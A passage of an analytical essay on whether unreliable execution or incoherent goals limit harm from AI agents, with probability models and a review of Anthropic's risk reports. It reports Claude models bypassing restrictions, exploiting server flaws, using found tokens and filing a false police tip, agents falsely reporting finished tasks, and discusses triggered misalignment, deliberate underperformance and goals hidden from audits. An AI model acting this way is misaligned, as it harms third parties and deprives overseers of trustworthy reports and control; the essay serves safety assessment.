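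A last worry is that training for success might produce a general tendency to seek power, since avoiding shutdown and gaining resources are useful for almost any goal. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave 76 prompts about such behaviour to successive versions of the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think. Another model judged that 38.2% of the responses showed power-seeking reasoning or something similar before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The share rose to 46.1% early in this training and fell to 11.8% by the end, so power-seeking responses did not steadily increase with more training. A second judge agreed on only 55% of responses at the peak, so the early rise is uncertain. The study also measured only what the model wrote, not what it would do as an agent.

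Together, these experiments favour the view that goals spread according to what training rewards, and give little support to the view that better execution alone makes them coherent. None of the experiments isolates the effect of long tasks. To do that, researchers would have to train two copies of a model with the same rewards, one on short tasks and one on long ones, and compare their goals in unrelated work.

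### Training for consistency directly

Developers could also try to make a model more coherent directly, without waiting for more reliable execution to make it so. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) argues that some bad behaviour comes from sensitivity to superficial features of a prompt and not from a stable preference. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond the same way with and without irrelevant additions, such as a leading question, and the additions then had less effect. *Position* (2026) proposes training models to give consistent answers when someone rewords a question, changes irrelevant details about the user or makes the prompt longer.

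Such training can produce uniform answers without giving a model a better reason for them. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four methods on two small models. The models answered multiple-choice questions, sometimes after a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less often, but correct hints lost about as much influence, even on questions the models could not answer correctly without a hint.

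The effect also depended on where the hint was. In training, it always came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. The models had mostly learned to give less weight to hints in the position used in training. If they had learned a steady goal of answering correctly, they should have kept following more of the good hints and resisted bad ones in any position.

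## Which harms need reliable execution and which need coherent goals

An agent can send one payment to a thief in a few correct steps, but gradually taking over a company's accounts requires thousands of correct steps and a goal that stays the same from day to day. Unreliable execution and incoherent goals therefore limit different harms, but people often treat either one as protection against harm in general. Similarly, some people see agents succeeding more often and worry that they must be acquiring a single goal.

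### Reassurance from failure at long tasks

The first argument starts from how often agents fail:

1. Agents often fail at long tasks.
2. A seriously harmful plan would be a long task.
3. Agents are no better at harmful tasks than at ordinary ones.
4. An agent that attempted a harmful plan would therefore fail.

In the terms that Bengio and colleagues use, the argument is that agents lack the capability to escape human control, whatever their propensity.

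The first step should state the date it applies to, because time horizons have grown so quickly that a plan too long for one model may not be too long for the next. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* limits its conclusion to the company's models of summer 2025, which it argues posed no significant risk of sabotage.

The second step is false for many harms, since a single command can delete a customer database. The third is plausible and may even be understated. In Zhou and Ackerman's competition, models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something plainly harmful. But breaking things is often easier than building them, so an agent that can't keep a software project running for a week may still be able to ruin it quickly.

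The conclusion also leaves out the harm that a failed attempt can cause. If the clumsy agent mistypes the number of the hidden account, the money may go to a stranger, and the company still loses it.

### Reassurance from shifting goals

The other argument is about what agents pursue:

1. An agent's goals change from one context to another.
2. Large-scale harm takes sustained work towards one outcome.
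3. None of the agent's harmful goals lasts long enough for that work.
4. The agent therefore has no lasting plan to carry out.

In the 2022 essay, Grace argues that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in many circumstances without taking every good opportunity to do so. Grace calls such systems pseudo-agents and imagines an economy full of them. One that worked to make Walmart profitable would plan strategy and forecast the market, as a person with that job would, but it would not build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, even if that would increase profit.

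Grace adds that an agent must have long-term goals to be dangerous. Someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to spend that time gathering resources to play better chess later.

This is a good reason to doubt that every useful agent would try to take over the world, but a much weaker reason to expect no harm, because the Walmart system could still cheat a supplier in the short term. The third step also holds only if nothing outside the agent preserves the goal between episodes.

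### Where the two get mixed up

Grace's essay shifts from goals to execution when it discusses whether a household machine made of fixed rules has the goal of a tidy house. Because nothing in the machine aims at tidiness, Grace expects that it would not find strange new ways to tidy, or "seek O reliably in novel circumstances", where O is the outcome. The lack of new methods does fit a machine without the goal, but unreliability in new circumstances may only be poor execution. In a house with a spiral staircase, the machine might stop tidying because it has no rule for the stairs, not because its goal has changed.

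The slide matters little for that machine, because its apparent goal and its skill both come from one list of rules. A trained agent can have either without the other. The switching agent could find ingenious new ways to hide money whenever its task was tax planning, so evidence that its goals shift would not be evidence that it was unskilled.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes the opposite mistake of inferring goals from ability. One example is a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks a system trained on most of human knowledge is unlikely to do this, partly because any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake. When Thorstad suggested the strategy to GPT-4o, the model rejected it as inefficient. But the ability to explain a mistake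 doesn't show that a system's goals would keep it from making one, and stated preferences have proved a poor guide to action. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes picked up a useless key. The model was small and the error trivial, but it was the same kind of error as the simple agent's.

Thorstad's main argument is stronger and does not depend on incoherence. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law, and so would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. Even an agent that wanted some power might not want enough to disempower humanity.

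A person with those values is coherent, and will consistently refuse to rob the bank for the same reasons. This reassurance therefore works only if the restraining goals are present in every context. Incoherence makes an agent like the model that Khursheed and colleagues trained to answer harmful requests in maths form dangerous, because the agent loses its restraint in some contexts but keeps its skill.

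### The alarm about better performance

The matching alarm reads success as a sign of unity:

1. Agents are completing longer and longer tasks.
2. Completing a long task requires steering back to one outcome after each setback.
3. More capable agents therefore have more unified goals.
4. If such an agent's goal is misaligned, it will pursue that goal in all its work.

The second step, the argument from obstacles, supports coherence within a task, but the fourth step needs coherence across tasks. Coherence within tasks doesn't guarantee this, because an agent can finish every task it starts while pursuing a different goal in each.

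One critic of Grace's essay reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The critic argues that a superintelligent AI would probably come from an AI that kept modifying itself until it found nothing left to correct. It would then look coherent to itself and, because it was smarter than people, to them as well. That may be right about an AI that can rewrite itself freely, but the argument doesn't depend on task performance, and an agent could complete month-long projects without ever changing its own preferences. Evidence of AI systems revising their own preferences would therefore support this view far better than a chart of time horizons does. The critic also allows that if many weaker AIs built their successors together, economic pressures might matter more and could favour less goal-directed systems.

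### A model with two factors

Suppose a harmful project takes k episodes of m steps each. Each episode has the harmful goal with probability q, each step succeeds with probability p, and the project fails if any episode lacks the goal or any step goes wrong. If all these events are independent, then:

$$P(\text{project succeeds}) = q^k \times p^{km}$$

The first factor depends on the agent's goals, and the second depends on how errors compound over many steps. The table uses episodes of 50 steps. An agent with q = 0.1 has the harmful goal in a tenth of its episodes, like a switching agent whose trigger appears in one task in ten. An agent with q = 1 has it in every episode, like the clumsy agent.

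| Success per step | q = 0.1, one episode | q = 0.1, four episodes | q = 1, four episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6.1% | 0.001% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 9.5% | 0.008% | 82% |
| 100% | 10% | 0.01% | 100% |

Cutting errors from one step in a hundred to one in a thousand makes the agent that always has the harmful goal likely to succeed, when before it was likely to fail. The same improvement raises the other agent's chance of success in a single episode only from about 6% to 9.5%, and no further reduction in errors can raise it above 10%.

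On the four-episode project, better execution multiplies that agent's chance by six, but only to about one in 12,000. Even perfect execution would raise it to just one in 10,000, because it would not make the agent's goals more coherent.

### Where the assumptions fail

The model treats every error as final, so it underestimates agents that repair their mistakes. But agents may have fewer chances to repair mistakes in secret projects than in ordinary work, because a mistake can alert someone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, so the agent can't try again in that episode.

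Independence between episodes is a more fragile assumption. These are the four-episode figures for the agent with q = 0.1 and 99.9% success per step:

| How the episodes are linked | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1⁴ × 0.999²⁰⁰ | 0.008% |
| Each episode passes the goal to the next with probability 90% | 0.1 × 0.9³ × 0.999²⁰⁰ | 6.0% |
| One trigger sets the goal in all four | 0.1 × 0.999²⁰⁰ | 8.2% |

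A modest link between episodes therefore helps the project far more than perfect execution would. A shared trigger is also quite likely, since episodes in the same project tend to be similar. If the switching agent spends a year on a company's tax plan, the label that sets off its harmful goal may appear every day. Someone who knows the trigger could deliberately add it to every task, which would make q equal to 1.

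Memory could provide the other link. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes a two-week trial of agents running on Claude Opus or the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Each agent could edit its own instructions and memory files. The software was also meant to prompt each agent about every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, which the agent could have used to pursue a goal over many sessions. The agents did this very rarely. They usually asked people for detailed instructions instead, in one case even after being told to act autonomously.

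That is mildly reassuring about those agents. It shows that agents can have a way to carry a goal between episodes and make little use of it. The scheduling software often failed during the trial, which may partly explain why they were so passive, although the researchers repaired it and still saw no change without explicit instructions. The agents were also not pursuing a harmful goal that they had reason to write down. The trial took place in early 2026, and a later model might use the same files differently.

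The formula also requires four particular episodes to have the harmful goal, but some projects can be continued whenever the next harmful episode occurs. Suppose the switching agent opens a hidden account in one episode, and no harmless episode closes or reports it. The next harmful episode can then continue the project if the agent can tell from the files how far it has got. Leaving execution errors aside, an agent with q = 0.1 has a 58% chance of at least four harmful episodes in 40. Incoherent goals would slow this project down without preventing it. They give much better protection when the harmless episodes undo the harmful ones, or when the work has a deadline.

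### Four kinds of harm

The table compares an accident with three kinds of deliberate harm.

| Harm | Does unreliable execution hold it back? | Do incoherent goals hold it back? | Where unreliability adds harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident, such as deleting the wrong files | No, it is a common cause | No, because no harmful goal is needed | More errors mean more accidents |
| One damaging act, such as a payment to a thief | Only slightly, because it takes few steps | They limit how often it happens | A slip may hurt someone else, such as the owner of another account |
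| A long project within one episode, such as stealing a database piece by piece | Yes, unless the agent repairs its errors | Only if the goal changes during the episode | An abandoned attempt can leave systems broken |
| A project spread over many episodes, such as taking over a company's accounts | Yes, unless the agent repairs its errors | Yes, unless memory, a shared trigger or waiting links the episodes | Failed stages can do damage even if the project never succeeds |

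Neither limit offers much protection against a single damaging act. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a five-step act about 95% of the time. It needs to pursue the harmful goal in only one episode, even if it pursues different goals in all the others.

Both reassurances are strongest for harms that require a project spread over many episodes, such as taking over the world. The best-known warnings about AI describe harms of this kind, which may be why the reassurances sound so general. It is fair to say that today's agents would fail at a takeover or stop pursuing it, but neither claim applies to an agent deleting a database.

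Shapira and colleagues describe examples of unreliability causing harm. They gave agents email accounts and command-line access, and encouraged twenty researchers to try to break the agents. One agent disabled its email client, treating this as a way to keep something confidential. It had no tool for deleting emails and did not properly check whether the sensitive information was gone, so it lost the use of its email without achieving its aim. In several other cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not.

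False reports of success can do more damage than the original failure. If an agent wrongly reports that it deleted a confidential file, the owner has no reason to check and delete it themselves. The trial cannot show how common such failures are, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and needed only one example to prove that a weakness existed. It does show that unreliable execution doesn't make an agent with access to real systems safe, even when its goal is harmless.

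### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides a test of these categories. It groups Claude's unintended actions into four types: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September.

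The descriptions of the last two types include an immediate aim, to reach restricted data or get past a tool's limits, while those of the first two give only the action.

Park's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한 모델 행동 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the findings, adds that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". When Claude could not finish a task as given, it went around the restriction instead of stopping. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool hosted by a university for a scientific analysis. It extracted code through a script on the university's server, then exploited a flaw to run the calculation there. In another, the newer Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and used it to request data directly from the server.

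Park observes that the behavior in all the examples was aimed at finishing the task. If Park is right, most of them belong in the table's second row, as single damaging acts that served an assigned task. None of them needed a goal that lasted beyond the episode, so incoherence across contexts offered no protection. Unreliable execution might have helped, because a model that could not find the token would have had to stop at the restriction. In cases like this, greater skill makes the harm possible.

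The cases also fit the argument from obstacles, with the restrictions as the obstacles, but only within a single task. The agent would behave the same way whether it had one general goal of finishing whatever it started or took a new goal from each instruction.

The best-known case is harder to classify. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, one of the pages was a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. The police received the same false tip regardless of why the model sent it, but this was an accident if the model took the page for an exercise. If it would have completed its example task whatever the page was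 for, the case belongs with the others.

According to Park, Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. That would be a third remedy, besides more reliable execution and more coherent goals, because an agent can competently pursue an assigned goal without having clear limits on what it may do. Anthropic does not expect clearer instructions to be enough, since people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

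Anthropic runs an evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, which raises the chance that at least one run does harm. If the chance in each run is one in a thousand, the chance over 1,000 runs is 63%. Some unintended actions are far more common than one in a thousand. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of a test, or 21%, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In the test, run by Britain's AI Security Institute, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models.

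That 21% is the share of episodes in which the actions took place. It depends on execution as well as on what the model was pursuing, so using it as q would be a mistake. Suppose every such action came from an unintended goal and took 50 steps. If the model got 99.9% of steps right, it would have had the goal in about 22% of episodes, but if it got 99% right, it would have had the goal in about 35%. If the model had instead misunderstood the boundaries of the test, the share of episodes with an unintended goal could be zero.

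## How developers' risk reports use the two limits

Before a company releases an AI model, it has to judge how likely the model is to pursue a harmful goal and how likely it would be to succeed. Anthropic has published its judgements in a series of risk reports since October 2025. It considers whether the actions of a model with powerful access inside an organisation, such as Anthropic itself, could make a later catastrophe more likely. The company treats unreliable execution and the absence of coherent harmful goals as separate premises, so the reports also record how each has held up as its models improved.

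### Two premises about Claude Opus 4

In its pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was "unreliable at highly complex tasks", especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of unsupervised work. It argued separately that the model was "unlikely to have dangerous goals or values that are stable across interactions", though it might still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts. In this report and the later ones, Anthropic also claims that the models have only a limited ability to conceal harmful actions.

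The evidence for unreliability came from published tests of autonomy and cybersecurity skills, and from informal testing inside Anthropic. Opus 4 made clear errors even on small software projects, where the company had tried hardest to get good performance. It occasionally got sums with two- or three-digit numbers wrong, used software functions that did not exist, and tried to receive payments into accounts it had made up. Earlier Claude models had similar problems.

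Anthropic supported the premise about goals mainly with an alignment audit, in which testers put the model in many situations and look for signs of unintended goals. It added evidence from monitoring, experience with similar models after their release, and how it had trained the model. It tested its auditing methods on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

Anthropic was moderately confident of both premises. It concluded that they gave strong reassurance about harm that requires long, reliable execution, but less about harm from one-off actions. It did not consider the premises sufficient on their own, so it also assessed nine specific pathways to catastrophe.

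### Coherent and context-dependent misalignment

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, defines two kinds of misalignment. A model with coherent misaligned goals is motivated by them across a wide range of ordinary interactions and pursues them flexibly in quite different situations. A model with context-dependent misalignment takes on a dangerous goal in a narrow set of interactions and does nothing elsewhere to further or hide it. The switching agent fits the second definition.

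Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a spectrum of misalignment. It runs from a single misaligned agent behind most of what the model does to misalignment that appears only with one particular prompt, and rarely even then.

Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more dangerous than context-dependent misalignment, partly because the best chances to do damage may be rare, and a model that is misaligned in most contexts is more likely to be misaligned when one comes up. Such a model can also spread many small steps across episodes, with each step preparing for a later one. A model with context-dependent misalignment can do this only if its first misaligned episode strongly influences what later episodes contain, or if the same trigger keeps appearing. These two conditions also made the four-episode project feasible.

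A further reason is that training is more likely to have exposed a goal that is active in most contexts than one that is rarely active, so if such a goal has survived, it has probably come to look harmless. Another is that if models misbehave only rarely, a company can use some of them to check others, provided they do not all fail at the same time.

But a coherent goal is also easier to find, because more situations bring it out. A narrow trigger may never come up in testing, and without it the model behaves well, so testers have nothing to find. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to misbehave only under an uncommon condition. The company's audit missed the problem, although its monitoring detected the harmful behaviour. Anthropic therefore treats context-dependent misalignment as less severe but harder to rule out. Its main concern is that a trigger might coincide with an opportunity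 for serious harm, which it expects to be rare but possible.

The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that this kind of misalignment is much less dangerous. The trigger could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or its discovery that it has a lot to gain. If an opportunity for harm is itself the trigger, the misalignment will appear every time such an opportunity does, however rarely that happens. Anthropic concedes part of this, since it sees some reason to expect that a model's tendency to attempt a harmful task will correlate with good opportunities for it.

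The April report also suggests a rough measure of coherence, the fraction of possible inputs that produce misaligned processing inside the model. This measures how widespread the misalignment is, but not whether a single goal explains it. A model that did harm in every context, but for conflicting ends, would get the highest possible score. In February, Anthropic had described a milder case, an experimental model that sometimes behaved unacceptably. Its misbehavior varied so much between settings that the company attributed it to a general tendency to misbehave rather than to a coherent goal.

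By August, the company had separated coherence from pervasiveness. In thezvi's paraphrase of the new definitions, misalignment is coherent if it serves some goal or set of preferences, and pervasive if it occurs over a broad range of inputs. This is an improvement because the definitions now allow for the switching agent, whose misalignment is coherent but not pervasive.

### Which premise weakened

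The table summarises the claims in each report. The February row also covers Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader assessment that makes the same claims about Opus 4.6.

| Report and model | Reliability | Coherent misaligned goals | Context-dependent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Opus 4 | Unreliable at complex tasks, especially beyond tens of minutes | Unlikely | Possible in rare, isolated contexts |
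| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | Not fully reliable at many tasks that take a specialist hours | Very unlikely | Dangerous forms uncommon, if there are any |
| April 2026, Mythos Preview | Not fully reliable at many tasks that take hours or days | No evidence of any; moderate confidence | Harder to rule out |
| August 2026, Mythos 5 and an internal model | Not yet able to get right everything a catastrophe would require | Very unlikely, if severe and pervasive | Expected harm low, with less confidence |

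The reliability premise weakened most. In February, Anthropic called its case for limited autonomy "more tenuous than for any previous model". It relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff thought that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They said the model struggled to manage week-long tasks and to understand the organisation's priorities. But with new surrounding software, it made one program run 427 times faster, well above the 300-fold gain that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. Some of the model's limits evidently came from its tools, and better tools can remove such limits without a new model.

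In April, Anthropic accepted that Mythos Preview might be able to do every task the listed harms require if it had enough computing time, no monitoring, and the chance to fail and try again. Anthropic therefore largely stopped relying on limits to the model's abilities, except limits on its reliability and its capacity for covert action. What remained of the original premise was mostly unreliable execution, as distinct from a lack of ability.

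The premise about goals also weakened, but less. In February, Anthropic ruled out dangerous coherent goals in Opus 4.6 "with high but not perfect confidence". In April, it had only moderate confidence that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the listed harms. Mythos Preview was a larger step up in capability than earlier releases, so good experience with its predecessors was weaker evidence about how it would behave. It also had a known tendency to ignore instructions and norms when something blocked its task.

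The company's ratings of particular pathways show the same decline. The February and April reports share six pathways, and for three of them the company rated the reassurance from a lack of harmful propensity lower in April. The rating fell from strong to moderate for deliberately doing poor safety research and for corrupting the training data of later models, and from moderate to weak for setting up an unmonitored copy of the model.

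All this happened even though Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, by nearly all of the company's measures. Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would, because clients hire the guide for harder climbs. Similarly, Anthropic gave a more dependable model more access and less supervision.

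The overall risk rating stayed at "very low" through these reports. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary in the system card for Mythos 5, the document released with the model, from "low" back to "very low". The August report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates to the 14th, raised the rating to "low". According to thezvi, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents and greater uncertainty, but thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The change therefore cannot be attributed to either premise.

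One supporting argument about goals did weaken. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), an essay on the August report, describes Anthropic's argument that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely in a model not deliberately trained to have it. The company was less confident of this after a hacking incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. It had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of the British test in which Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations.

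### Mistakes drop out of the assessment

In February, Anthropic listed three ways a model might cause a catastrophe. It might pursue dangerous goals persistently, pursue them only in some situations, or make an innocent mistake when the stakes were high. The April and August reports exclude innocent mistakes. That is reasonable in an assessment of misalignment, but a low risk rating no longer covers the harm that unreliable execution causes by itself.

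The exclusion is also hard to apply consistently, because a mistake can lead to misalignment. thezvi reports an example from the AI researcher Nate Soares, in which an agent with no harmful goal carelessly sets up other agents or trains a new model, and may thereby create one with a harmful goal.

### How often and how difficult

The Opus 4.6 report rates eight pathways by frequency, meaning how often the AI would have to act harmfully, and complexity, meaning how difficult the hardest action would be. These ratings correspond roughly to the two factors in the model of a harmful project: how many episodes need the harmful goal, and how hard it is to get the steps right. The table shows four of the pathways.

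| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Reassurance from lack of propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing deliberately poor work throughout safety research | High | Low | Strong |
| Distorting decisions in a major government | High | Moderate | Strong |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Undermining a few important safety experiments | Low | High | Moderate |

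Anthropic reasons that a model would need a consistent goal to act harmfully in many independent contexts, and that tests would probably have revealed one. A few well-chosen harmful acts could come from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts and that testing missed. For those pathways, the company relies more on the difficulty of the acts and on catching the model when it makes an error. This approach is sensible, but it means that protection against rare, difficult harms depends on unreliable execution, the limit that has weakened fastest.

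The August report turns the argument into a formula. It divides misalignment into the kinds Anthropic already knows about, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. For each, as thezvi describes it:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{it occurs}) \times E[\text{harm} \mid \text{it occurs}] \times \text{share of harm not prevented}$$

The first factor is about goals, and execution mainly affects the second. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic argues that context-dependent misalignment would do little expected harm because a model would have to get too many things right, which is a limit on execution. The essay treats this as a rule of thumb more than an argument. For pervasive misalignment, it finds no estimate of the second factor. Anthropic argues that this kind is very unlikely to occur and, with less confidence, that the company could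 prevent some of the harm. The argument about pervasive misalignment, which would do the most damage, therefore rests mainly on evidence about goals.

### Better execution can weaken the evidence about goals

The two premises are distinct, but the evidence that a model has no dangerous goals depends partly on its unreliable execution. In tests before its release, Opus 4.6 occasionally made mistakes in date arithmetic, ignored tools it could have used, and deleted files by accident. Anthropic treats these errors as indirect evidence that the model was not reliable enough to keep signs of a hidden goal out of a large number of tests, which is one reason to trust the audit that found no dangerous goals.

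Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a coherent misaligned goal. A model with such a goal tries to behave well in every test but sometimes slips and reveals it, while a model without one never appears to have it. The table shows what the tester should conclude after 1,000 independent tests with no sign of the goal.

| Chance of a revealing slip in each test | Chance that a model with the goal passes all 1,000 | Remaining chance that the model has the goal |
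|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 0.0005% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 3.9% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 9.1% |

A clean record is almost proof that the goal is absent if the slip rate is 1%, but it is very weak evidence if the slip rate is 0.01%. Better execution can therefore weaken the evidence even when the model's goals haven't changed.

General reliability may be a poor guide to this slip rate, because a model could get better at software without getting better at hiding a goal. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview, though far more capable than Opus 4.6, did not consistently beat it on tests of covert ability. General and covert abilities could still improve together in later models. In August, thezvi noted that Anthropic had acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert abilities.

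Some evidence about goals does not depend on a model making mistakes. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had an earlier model read the code for its training tasks and score each from 0 to 100 for how far it might encourage power-seeking. Apart from a few tasks where the scoring failed, none scored above 18. Researchers also put several weeks of work into studying the model's internal activity. Anthropic thinks this would probably have revealed misaligned goals that were active in many contexts, but not goals that were active only in contexts the researchers did not study. As models become more reliable, developers will have to rely more on these methods, which currently help least with misalignment that appears only in some contexts.

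Evidence that a model is unreliable also depends on its goals, because a model with a harmful goal might fail tasks on purpose. In the pilot report, Anthropic gave three reasons to doubt that Opus 4 had done so. Its training had pushed hard for better performance, apparent unreliability would make people less willing to give the model access, and its results fitted a gradual trend across earlier models. These are good reasons, and they keep the argument from being circular. Still, a very reliable model with a coherent harmful goal might produce evidence that it is unreliable and has no such goal.

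Treating the two doubts as independent could understate the chance that both premises are false. If each premise has a 5% chance of being false and the two are independent, the chance that both are false is 0.25%. If one is false whenever the other is, that chance is 5%, twenty times as high.

Unreliability also reduces risk because people check the work of models that make mistakes. In April, Anthropic reported that its staff did not trust Claude with any critical part of their research without human review or other checks, because it often made mistakes. The same checks would limit the damage if Claude did poor work deliberately. On projects that are someone's main priority, the company thought deliberately poor work was unlikely to reverse the overall conclusions or to more than quadruple the time needed to get an experiment right. It expects this protection to weaken as models become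 more reliable. People might then stop checking before anyone has better evidence about the models' goals.

### METR's reviews and other developers

METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report. Anthropic gave METR the passages it had removed from the public version, along with further documentation on the limits of Opus 4's autonomy. Anthropic edited the report in response to METR and its own internal reviewers, and published METR's review with it.

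METR disagrees most clearly with the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's general risk report from February 2026. Anthropic rated the risk from AI that automates this work as very low, and described Opus 4.6 as far from able to automate it fully. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR later updated its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in the update (METR, 2026).

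The risk could still have been low despite that criticism, since an inadequate argument can have a true conclusion. The criticism applies to the section on automated research, where the model's limited ability is central, and not to the separate claims about coherent goals in the section on sabotage. It is a reason for caution about the argument from limited ability, which Anthropic relied on less in April.

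Less information is available about other developers. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* discusses how a misaligned goal might spread from one running copy of a model to others. Redwood expects this risk to grow as companies let AI systems retain more information between tasks. It finds that no AI company has explicitly discussed the risk, except Anthropic in its report on Mythos Preview. This slightly understates Anthropic's coverage, because its February report on Opus 4.6 already had a short section on the subject.

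If Redwood is otherwise right, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not publicly addressed one of the main ways a context-dependent goal could come to function like a coherent one. They could still assess a model's abilities and goals separately elsewhere in their safety work, because that doesn't require considering how a goal might spread.
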